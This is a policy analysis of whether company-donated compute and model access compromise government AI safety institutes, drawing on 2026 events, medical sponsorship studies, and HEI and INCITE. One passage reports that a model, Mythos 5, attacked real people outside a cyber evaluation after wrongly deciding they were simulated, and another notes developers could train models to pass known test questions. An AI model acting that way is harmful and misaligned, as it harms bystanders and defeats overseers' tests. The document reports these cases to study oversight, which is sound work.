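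Evaluators of this kind might have used an employee's access to check OpenAI's pledge by comparing the team's quarterly budget with the company's total, reading the refused requests for extra chips, and asking the managers how they calculated the 20%. They would also have had less to lose than the staff because they held no equity in the company.

It is less certain how much the present evaluators can see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirms that the company has begun working with them and proposes that legislation cover both auditing and embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Time also limits what evaluators can see. Apollo Research's team is at OpenAI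 for four months, which would cover only one or two budgets if OpenAI still reviews compute quarterly, as it did in 2024.

An agreement could fix most of this by giving the evaluators access to the scheduler's logs and the compute budget, and the right to publish a few totals each year: the company's GPU-hours, the part it reserved for safety research, the part safety teams used, and the requests it refused. Those totals would reveal far less about how a company builds its models than its source code does, and OpenAI already lets its outside assessors see some of its source code.

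## Does relying on companies' compute weaken the independence of government research?

When government researchers rely on companies' compute, the companies gain several ways to pressure them, but there is no public case of a company using donated compute to punish or steer a government institute. The two most serious interruptions of 2026 came from the US government and did not involve the supply of chips. It asked American developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and it stopped its own testing centre, CAISSI, from publishing.

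In this section, government researchers count as independent if they can choose their question, run the test they think best, publish the result, and keep working after a result that displeases whoever supplies their compute or models. They may have only some of these freedoms. CAISSI, for example, can test closed models but can't publish what it finds.

### How a supplier could gain influence

A company can cancel credits or close accounts in the middle of a project, which may also waste the compute researchers have already used. For example, if they need 20,000 GPU-hours to train each of two models for a comparison and the company withdraws after the first, they have used half the compute but have no comparison. Developers have withheld models from a government institute, as AISI found in September 2026, but no developer is publicly known to have cancelled an institute's compute. Private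 evaluators are also exposed because OpenAI and Anthropic can limit their access or stop using them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026).

A donor can also decline to renew an agreement when it ends. This is much harder to recognise as pressure, because companies change their budgets for many reasons and rarely have to explain them. For example, AISI gave no reason for dropping the second round of its Alignment Project, and nothing suggests that a funder was unhappy with the first. Nvidia's donation to British researchers runs for five years. Researchers who hope for another may hesitate to criticise Nvidia's products towards the end, though this is only an inference from their incentives.

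A company that runs the computers used for government research may be able to see the work. A developer that receives an institute's test questions could train its model to pass the test. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 30 of 100 questions. If the developer trains it to refuse those 30, the model will get a perfect score next time, even if it still helps with similar questions that weren't on the test. No developer is publicly known to have done this with a government's questions, but officials do take precautions. When CAISSI looked for a company to host open models, it required that the company keep no record of CAISSI's prompts.

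Developers often have good reasons to see a report before publication, such as fixing a security flaw before criminals learn about it or removing a trade secret. But they can also use a right to review reports to delay or soften bad news. A delay of two or three months may make a report much less useful, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The published accounts of AISI's and CAISSI's agreements don't include the rules for such reviews, so outsiders can't tell how much power the companies have over what is published.

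#### Would researchers censor themselves?

Researchers who expect to need a company's help again may leave out a criticism without anyone asking them to. This is the hardest effect to detect, because the omission leaves no record.

At least one AISI report is evidence against the idea that relying on companies' compute weakens the independence of government research. During one of the institute's cyber evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,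 that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

AISI published this on 23 October. The next day, the government announced Anthropic's contribution to the AI Biosecurity Lab. Anthropic had presumably agreed to contribute before the report came out, but it didn't withdraw afterwards.

This is good evidence that AISI can publish unwelcome findings about a company it depends on, but weaker evidence that it always does. The incident happened in AISI's own evaluation, so AISI had its own conduct to explain and would have looked worse if it had stayed silent. A disappointing result from a routine test would be easier to leave out.

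A later AISI letter criticised the industry as a whole. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. No company would welcome that criticism, but it is easier for AISI to make because it doesn't single anyone out.

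#### People who change sides

Staff move in both directions between the companies and the institutes. Elizabeth Kelly led the US institute under President Biden and has since joined Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access to AI*. Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI, became the American centre's head of AI safety. AISI has also hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

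An official who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, and one who used to work there may share its assumptions. There is no public evidence that either has changed a finding. Moving staff between government and developers also has benefits, because few people outside the companies have trained or tested models of this size.

In one official's case, the political harm from an industry connection is better documented than any bias. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the American centre. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

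### Britain's testers lose access to a model

Developers let AISI test their models before release under voluntary agreements. These agreements offer little protection, as became clear in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports. The authorities had found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, Anthropic withdrew the models from the world market for several weeks.

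The restrictions covered even the foreign staff of American AI companies, so British scientists working on a developer's cluster would also have lost access, no matter how many chips the developer had reserved for them. By August the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, but only to approved American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI. Others feared that AISI would permanently lose access to the most advanced models.

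Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the new model. A rule that excluded everyone abroad explains AISI's exclusion better than retaliation does. Suspecting retaliation would still be reasonable, because by 9 September AISI had also published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports.

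#### The request from Washington

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

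The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models. This is a serious reason, because if a model can find weaknesses in computer networks, it makes sense to repair the most important ones before more people can use it. The official also described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, unless American officials had already reviewed that model.

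The companies had to either disappoint AISI or risk angering the White House, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, which summarizes Politico's report. Anthropic seems to have gone along with the White House. It was also preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to avoid a fight with its own government. An institute can therefore lose access without having displeased its supplier.

Even a short American review could take up most of the time AISI has to test a model before launch. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. If a developer finishes a model 35 days before its public launch and only American officials have access for the first 30, AISI has five days left. It could run some tests, but the developer would have little time to fix any problems AISI found.

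AISI could often use a model as an ordinary customer after its launch. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, reports that the request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. But customers don't normally get a version with its safeguards removed, and a warning is less useful once the public has the model. AISI also could not buy access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to organisations in the United States.

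#### How far AISI recovered

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only model he named. The Indian Express adds that AISI was working with the US government on these assessments, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

The announcement therefore shows that AISI had access to at least one of the newest models. It doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1 or must now wait for an American review each time. Narayan was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models because of its conversations with Washington, but he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

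Compute doesn't appear to have been the problem at any point. AISI had public money and a share of Britain's supercomputers throughout, but neither could replace a model that its developer, Anthropic, would not hand over. The pressure came from a government rather than from the company.

Donated compute isn't safe from government intervention, because a government that can ask a company to hold back a model can also ask it to hold back credits. American companies provide most of the cloud and model credits promised to British researchers. The law might treat credits differently, because ordinary cloud computing is less sensitive than a new model that can break into networks, but nobody has tested this yet.

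### America's testing centre stops publishing

CAISSI continued to test models in 2026, but in June Trump administration officials told the centre, then called CAISI, to stop releasing its assessments while the government implemented that month's executive order. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His office later sent the request about British testers.

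In the same report, people familiar with the matter say the Commerce Department's web page on the May testing agreements disappeared because of an instruction from White House officials. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) could not explain the disappearance at the time.

The pause on publication was still in place in November, although the administration had made progress with the order. By early August the White House had reportedly met its deadline for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not publish the framework. Congress began to ask that month why the centre had stopped releasing its reports.

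By then the centre also had no permanent leader. Burns's successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, was acting director. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

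#### Would being closer to the president help?

Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's judgements, and that officials might change or play down findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders can't check while the reports stay secret.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects to the administration treating AI safety as a matter of national security. He argues that this favours secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. The administration has also refused to release important documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

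Other people think that working more closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre had little influence when it was further away, which strengthens their case. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the government restricted the model in June. Transformer reports that the centre's work made little difference to the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over among themselves. Neither the companies nor the rest of the government had to listen to the centre.

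AISI shows that an institute can be close to the head of government and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter about the limits of current safety techniques (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). But AISI is part of a government department, so a prime minister who disliked its findings might ask it not to publish them.

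There are also good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could teach criminals to do the same. That risk justifies leaving out methods or delaying a report until someone has fixed the flaw. But it doesn't seem to require months without any public assessments, since AISI publishes work on the same kinds of danger.

OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, unexpectedly talked to officials about preserving the centre's power and publicly called for it to have more resources. This suggests that companies don't always want weak testers. OpenAI may believe in the centre's work, but it may also prefer scientists it knows to security officials who might delay its releases.

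The episode suggests that a company wanting to influence a government institute may have more success lobbying the institute's superiors than threatening to cut its compute credits. OpenAI lobbied in the centre's favour, but another company could use the same contacts to ask for less testing.

### What medicine found about sponsors

AI safety research is too new to have good statistics on whether funding changes results. Medical researchers have studied this question in their own field for decades. The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines evidence from many medical studies.

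The reviewers collected 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. They combined results that were similar enough and expressed the difference as a risk ratio, where 1 means that both groups of studies reached a given outcome equally often.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers combined |
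|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusion was favourable | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harms were favourable | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to match their results.

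Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A company can still make its drug look good by comparing it with a weak alternative in a well-run trial, or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the gap may also arise without bias, since companies may fund the drugs most likely to work.

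#### How far this carries over

The closest equivalent in AI is a developer paying outsiders to test its own model, as OpenAI does. A company that donates compute to a government institute has a weaker tie to the research, because the state still pays the salaries and the company doesn't normally design the study. Nvidia's donation creates an even weaker tie, since most of the models that researchers test are not Nvidia's.

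The outcomes differ too. Drug trials mainly test whether a product works, while AISI and CAISSI look for what could go wrong. The review could combine only four papers on harms, and its estimate is too uncertain to show whether sponsorship matters for them.

AI may be more vulnerable than medicine in one respect. A developer can change or retire a closed model before anyone repeats a test, whereas independent doctors can usually obtain a drug once it is on sale and run their own trial.

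There are also too few AI evaluations to detect a bias of the size that the Cochrane review found, so the absence of measured bias in AI is very weak evidence that there is none. A researcher would need about 200 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 64% at the usual significance level. The American centre had completed just over 40 in total by May 2026, and many of those are not public.

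The medical evidence is still a good reason for caution. It suggests that a field's results can favour its sponsors even when its researchers are honest and use sound methods. Advance registration would help here, as well as in audits of safety compute, provided institutes also published at least the main result of each evaluation. Anyone could then see how many tests never led to a report.

### Would several donors, public money or owned chips help?

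A common reply is that an institute can protect its independence by taking compute from several companies, paying for some of it with public money, and owning machines. Each measure helps against some threats but not others.

| Protection | A company stops its gift | A developer withholds a closed model | Washington limits foreign access | The institute's own government stops publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
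| Several donors | The others can continue | Tests of other companies' models continue | Helps only if some suppliers are outside American control | No help |
| Public money | Can pay for a replacement | No help | No help with closed models | No help |
| Owned chips | Work on them continues | Research on open models continues | Research on open models continues, but new chips may be harder to buy | No help |
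| A legal duty to publish | No help | No help | No help | Makes silence harder to impose |

Having several donors works well when they make their decisions separately. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of an institute's compute, and each has a 10% chance of stopping in any given year:

- The chance that all four stop is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.
- The chance that at least one stops is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

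The institute is thus very unlikely to lose everything, though it will have smaller losses more often. But the calculation fails if one event can stop all four donors. The White House made its September request to OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. If a single request could cut off every donor, the chance of losing everything would be at least as high as the chance of such a request.

Having several donors would still make retaliation less effective. An institute that gets a quarter of its compute from OpenAI can risk annoying the company more easily than one that gets all of it there. AISI's relationships with several developers helped similarly in September, because it had already tested Astra when it missed testing Mythos 5.1. But results for one model can't replace results for another, so AISI still knew less about Mythos 5.1 than it wanted to.

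Publicly funded researchers do not need to please a donor, but their money comes from ministers, who have their own reasons to dislike a result. CAISSI's regular budget is public, and the government that pays for it stopped its reports.

Government-owned chips are the best protection for research on open models, because the models' developer can't interrupt it. Britain has Isambard-AI for such work, although the country depends on Nvidia or a rival for its next machine. Open models generally trail the best closed ones, so an institute that could study only open models would learn about the most dangerous abilities late.

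None of these protections would have prevented the main interruptions of 2026. The American centre and AISI already had a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing, and it didn't stop the White House from making its request. A firmer agreement between the two governments could let British testers start at the same time as American ones, or guarantee them a minimum number of days before release. Britain could also pass a law requiring companies to let AISI test a model before selling it there. That would give AISI more bargaining power over models meant for British customers, but a company could comply by keeping a model like Mythos 5.1 out of Britain.

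Legislation is the most promising remedy for CAISSI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would write the centre's role into law and make it harder for an administration to remove. To protect the centre's reports, the law would also have to require publication within a set time and limit what officials can withhold for security reasons.

Contracts could deal with the remaining risk from the companies. A donor could promise not to end its support early because of a finding, and to give several months' notice if it has to stop for another reason. It could also accept a fixed period for checking a report, after which the institute would be free to publish. These terms would place little burden on an honest donor, so a refusal would be a useful warning.

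## Who decides what the compute is used for?

A company can influence research without threatening anyone when the parties settle, before the work begins, what the compute is for, who can have it and what it can run.

### Where the agenda gets set

A donation's stated purpose rules out some projects before anyone applies. Nvidia's British donation is for the safety and security of AI agents, so a study of how chatbots affect lonely people would probably not qualify. The American Genesis Mission pledges are for science in areas such as energy and health, and it is unclear whether AI safety research qualifies.

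Rules about who may apply also affect what the compute is used for, because different applicants study different questions. Cambridge's supercomputer is open only to projects that take place in the UK. In one Genesis Mission funding round, large teams needed a private-sector partner, so a large team that no company wanted to join could not compete.

Whoever selects the projects decides which eligible questions get compute. AISI and its reviewers made the selections for the Alignment Project, though each funder could score applications by its own criteria. Nvidia hasn't published who will choose most of the projects in Britain, and the White House hasn't specified how federal agencies will share the companies' pledges.

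Credits also influence research because they can only be spent on certain products. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that universities that depend on a few providers may drift towards topics that suit those providers' platforms. It has no data on how often this happens, but the incentive is clear. Model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic will make it cheap for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab to work with those companies' models, but won't pay for work on others. In the United States, chipmakers Nvidia and AMD promised $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion, and code written for one company's chips often needs changes to run on the other's.

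Limits on publication discourage scientists from starting some projects, since few will spend a year on work they may have to keep secret. Companies that give academics access typically require approval before publication, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It is unclear whether Google DeepMind's agreement with AISI requires this too. In the United States, government officials, rather than a company, stopped CAISSI's reports.

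### Does access to compute change what people study?

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. After deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and the 50 highest-ranked universities participated more in the main AI conferences. Ahmed and Wahed used the unexpected timing of deep learning's rise to look for a causal effect. Their analysis of the papers' text suggested that compute was the reason the gap between large companies and lower-ranked universities widened, and they called this gap the "compute divide".

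*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that academic-only teams became less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The paper warns that influential models may get less outside scrutiny as a result.

It shows that the two trends coincided but doesn't establish that one caused the other. Academics may also have left these topics because companies hired them. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new PhDs go straight into industry, and earlier studies that found AI research narrowing as companies did more of it.

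Researchers with few chips can choose problems that need less compute. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that work on generative models, agents and models that combine text with images or sound used the most compute, while academics did well at making models smaller and more efficient. Allen and Taufer write that tight limits have often led academics to ideas that others later scaled up. A shortage of compute can therefore redirect research without making it worse. The new direction may still be a problem for safety, because finding a better way to shrink a model doesn't show whether a large model deceives its users.

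*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems behave, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 figures are unreliable because they are consistent with a total of only 34 papers, and the paper marks years with fewer than 50 as unstable.

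*Whose Safety?* links this shift to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers something new to attack and defend. Scarce compute is a poor explanation, because theory needs hardly any chips and a shortage should have made it more attractive. Companies influenced the agenda by releasing chatbots, without having to donate anything.

### Do companies study different risks from universities?

Strauss and colleagues made the most direct comparison of company and university safety research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities, and used a language model to help identify the 1,178 on safety and reliability. They credited each institution on a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

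The companies' safety work concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on bias and ethics was far more prominent at the universities. The team also searched all the papers' titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas where AI could do harm in everyday use. These areas accounted for 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Dividing the published counts by each group's total output gives a more detailed picture:

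| Area | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Errors and hallucinations | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The gap is wide for medicine and misinformation, but the two groups hardly differ on addiction or copyright, over which people have already sued AI companies. If companies avoided topics that could embarrass them, we would expect an equally wide gap there. The counts are tiny, though: 16 university papers against six company papers on persuasion, flattery and addiction, and three against two on copyright. Companies wrote proportionally twice as much as universities about errors and hallucinations, which matter to paying customers. Universities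 may write more about medicine because several have medical schools.

The comparison also covers only what companies chose to publish. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it was withholding more research. Strauss and colleagues left out the system cards that companies release with new models. *Brainrot* (2026), which searched such documents from leading American and Chinese developers, found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern from the start. Companies may therefore test for bias even when they publish few papers about it. *Brainrot* argues that the neglected risks are addiction and the loss of human skills.

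Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk for the companies' choice of topics, but they didn't test either explanation. They also compared companies' own staff with academics, which is weak evidence about what happens when a company gives compute to somebody else.

None of these studies proves that donors steer topics. A stronger test would be to randomly give half of a group of similar safety teams a company's credits and the other half the same amount of public compute, then compare what they studied. Nobody appears to have done this.

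Such a test might find pressure on both sides. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about AI that could take over AI research. Everyone interviewed from the leading companies engaged with the idea, while academics had often given it little thought. One participant described a fear in academia of losing funding just for discussing it. Replacing company compute with public compute wouldn't remove that kind of pressure.

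### Should companies have a say?

Developers have information about their models that a government institute can't easily get, such as usage records, incident reports, and the results of internal tests. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud and to develop malicious software. An institute that planned its research without such information could spend a year studying a failure that rarely happens. Developers also know which experiments their closed models and machines can support.

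The influence of companies' published work is some evidence of good judgement. The five companies in Strauss and colleagues' study produced fewer than half as many papers as the six universities but received 52% more citations. Even after accounting for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. Companies may choose better questions, but other researchers may also follow them because they have the best-known models.

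The case against company influence is that records that reveal important failures can also reveal the company's liabilities. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed logs may contain evidence of bias, leaked private data or manipulation. In their reading, companies' occasional disclosures deal almost entirely with misuse by users and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use. A company that donates compute could propose good projects on misuse in good faith and still never suggest studying whether its chatbot keeps people talking for too long.

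Such an omission is hard to notice because the donor doesn't have to reject anything, and the research on every question the donor does propose can still be good. The practical task is to use the companies' knowledge without letting them make the final choice. An American institute for air pollution research has tried to do this for more than 40 years.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a nonprofit funded by both the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), written when Greenbaum was HEI's president, describes how it began. From 1977 the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The EPA and the companies distrusted each other, and each side produced science to defend its position. The head of the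 EPA and the companies' chief executives wanted research that both sides could trust, and HEI opened in 1980.

Government and industry typically contribute similar amounts to the Health Effects Institute (HEI), according to *HEI Sponsors*. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018) puts the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million, or about $5 million a year. An equal sum from industry would bring the total to about $10 million a year, roughly CAISSI's annual allocation. *HEI Annual Report 2025* lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors, so HEI probably doesn't depend heavily on any one of them.

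#### How HEI separates money from decisions

The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors have to agree on HEI's board. The board appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors for approval. A research committee chooses the studies by competition, and a separate review committee examines the results, so the scientists who chose a study don't make the final judgment on whether it succeeded.

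HEI publishes all results, including those that show no effect, with a commentary by the review committee. Researchers can also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran. This makes it harder to run ten analyses and report only the one that favours a sponsor. HEI takes no position on policy because its board worries that people would read later findings as a defence of that position.

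Sponsors do influence HEI's general direction. HEI consults them on what they need to know when it writes its plan every five years, so the plan could leave out a subject they don't want studied. The committees' independence protects the choice of studies better than the choice of subjects.

#### What HEI has achieved

HEI started slowly. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's audit office, reported that HEI had started 49 projects, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and completed four of them. In 2022 Greenbaum counted nearly 400 studies, reanalyses and reviews.

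HEI's best-known success was arranging an independent reanalysis of two large studies that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The government had used the studies as the scientific basis for its 1997 air standards, and lawmakers and industry groups questioned whether they were reliable. The reanalysis team had access to all the data and confirmed the original findings in 2000. Although carmakers partly funded HEI, its work strengthened the evidence for stricter rules on air pollution.

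Most of this record comes from HEI's own accounts, and one famous case isn't enough to establish how often sponsors kept a subject out of a five-year plan. But the case shows that industry-funded research can produce results its sponsors don't want when those sponsors don't choose the researchers.

AI companies may be less willing to accept such an arrangement. The law required the carmakers to test their emissions, which gave them a reason to pay for science that others would believe, but the American agreements on testing AI models are voluntary. Research on a closed model's internals also needs the developer's cooperation throughout, whereas scientists can measure street air pollution without a carmaker's help. HEI's rules would therefore suit Nvidia's donation to Britain better than joint work on a developer's own cluster.

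### INCITE's rules for sharing supercomputers

HEI distributes money, so its example doesn't show how to handle problems like queues and unused chips. The US Department of Energy has long experience with such problems through INCITE, which awards up to 60% of the available time on the department's largest supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Researchers from any country, including company staff, can apply regardless of who funds them.

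INCITE's *Overview and Policies 2026* (2024) describes how the program selects proposals. Panels of outside scientists rank the proposals in their field. Typically, 5% to 10% of these reviewers have come from industry. Reviewers sign conflict-of-interest forms and leave the discussion of any proposal in which they have a stake. Computing specialists separately check whether each team's code can use the machine efficiently. The laboratories' computing directors and senior managers make the final choice, guided mainly by the panels' rankings.

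INCITE chose 75 projects from 143 proposals for 2026, according to OLCF (2026), the computing facility at Oak Ridge. Applicants requested more than 141 million node-hours, an average of nearly a million per proposal. A node-hour is one hour's use of one machine in the cluster, often with several chips. Awards on the largest machines usually start at 500,000 node-hours. Even with one chip per machine, an award of that size would provide 25 times the chip-hours that Tice and colleagues used to train one model, although the chips differ.

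#### After the award

Awards last one to three years, and projects longer than a year have to pass an annual review. Teams send regular progress reports. Each project also gets an expert adviser, who usually supports four or five projects at once, so 75 projects would need 15 to 19 advisers. If a company donates only chips, someone else has to pay for this help.

INCITE takes back some of the time that teams fail to use. Under the *Pullback Policy* at Argonne's computing facility (ALCF), a project that has used less than 15% of its allocation by 1 May can lose up to 15% of what remains. A team that had used only 100,000 of its million node-hours by then could lose up to 135,000. INCITE can give those hours to other researchers, whereas a company keeps the unused capacity when credits it issued expire.

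INCITE (2026) publicly lists each award of computing time with its lead researcher, machine, node-hours and a summary. One nuclear physics project, led by Gaute Hagen of Oak Ridge, received 1.2 million node-hours on a machine called Aurora, 1 million on Frontier and 200,000 on Polaris.

Companies that want to keep their results private can also use the machines if they pay the full cost. Older rules from ASCR, the department's office for scientific computing, required everyone else to make their results public. The newer policy document includes a request that teams acknowledge INCITE in their publications but no general duty to publish, so HEI's rule is stronger.

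#### Where INCITE would fall short

INCITE is too slow for an institute that wants to test a model before its release. Its call for proposals for 2027 opened in April 2026 and closed in mid-June, for time on the machines starting in January 2027. For urgent work, the laboratories keep up to 10% of the time on their machines for awards that their directors can make all year round. The remaining 30% goes through another Department of Energy programme with its own annual competition.

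INCITE treats potential impact as the most important criterion, which could also disadvantage some safety research. Reviewers may see little impact in repeating a company's safety test, even though that is how outsiders find out whether the company's result was right. A safety programme that borrowed INCITE's process would need to give reviewers different instructions.

### Terms for a compute agreement

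The two models cover most of what a government would need in a contract with a donor. Suppose a company offers compute for safety research in Britain. The agreement could contain these terms:

- Amount: the donor provides 10 million H100-hours a year. If it switches to another chip, it provides enough hours to do the same work.
- Length: the agreement lasts five years, and the parties decide on renewal by the end of the fourth.
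- Selection: the government and the donor agree on a board, which appoints a research committee and a separate review committee without seeking either party's approval.
- Publication: researchers publish without the donor's permission and report every analysis. The donor has 30 days to point out security flaws or trade secrets, and the review committee decides what to remove.
- Logs: the donor sees the total hours used, while an independent operator keeps the detailed records and shows them only to an auditor.
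- Public account: the operator publishes each project's leader, purpose, hours awarded and hours used once a year.

The numbers are illustrative, but a real contract should also fix the amount in GPU-hours rather than dollars.

#### Dividing the hours

The Department of Energy's split between programmes is a starting point. Of the 10 million hours, 6 million could go to an annual open competition and 3 million to questions that the government considers urgent. The last million would be available at any time for tests of new models. A million hours would keep about 114 chips running all year or train 50 models like those of Tice and colleagues. Unused hours would return to the shared pool, not to the donor.

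Donors could propose questions for any of the three parts, as HEI's sponsors do for its five-year plans. The research committee could reserve part of the open competition for subjects that no donor had suggested, and publish the donors' suggestions so that others could see what they left out.

#### Keeping the logs private

Research is easiest to keep private from the donor when the chips belong to a cloud company or a public laboratory. The operator bills the donor for the hours used and doesn't pass on the code, prompts or results.

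Keeping test questions confidential is harder on a developer's own cluster, because the company's staff run the machines. The contract could limit access to a few named security staff and forbid them from passing test questions to the people who train the company's models, but the institute would still have to trust the company to enforce this. If the developer agreed to install a copy of the model on machines outside the company, the institute could use its most sensitive questions only there.

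Some research, such as a study of whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it, needs records of real use as well as chips and a model. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of this data with privacy protections, and giving accredited auditors more of it under confidentiality agreements. A compute contract could include such access. Without it, the donor would have a say over the research topic because it holds the data.

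#### Making influence visible

A public account would be more useful if it also covered unsuccessful applications. INCITE keeps proposals confidential unless the applicants agree to release them, which protects their ideas. An operator could still publish totals by subject, such as how many hours of compute applicants requested for persuasion research and how many they received.

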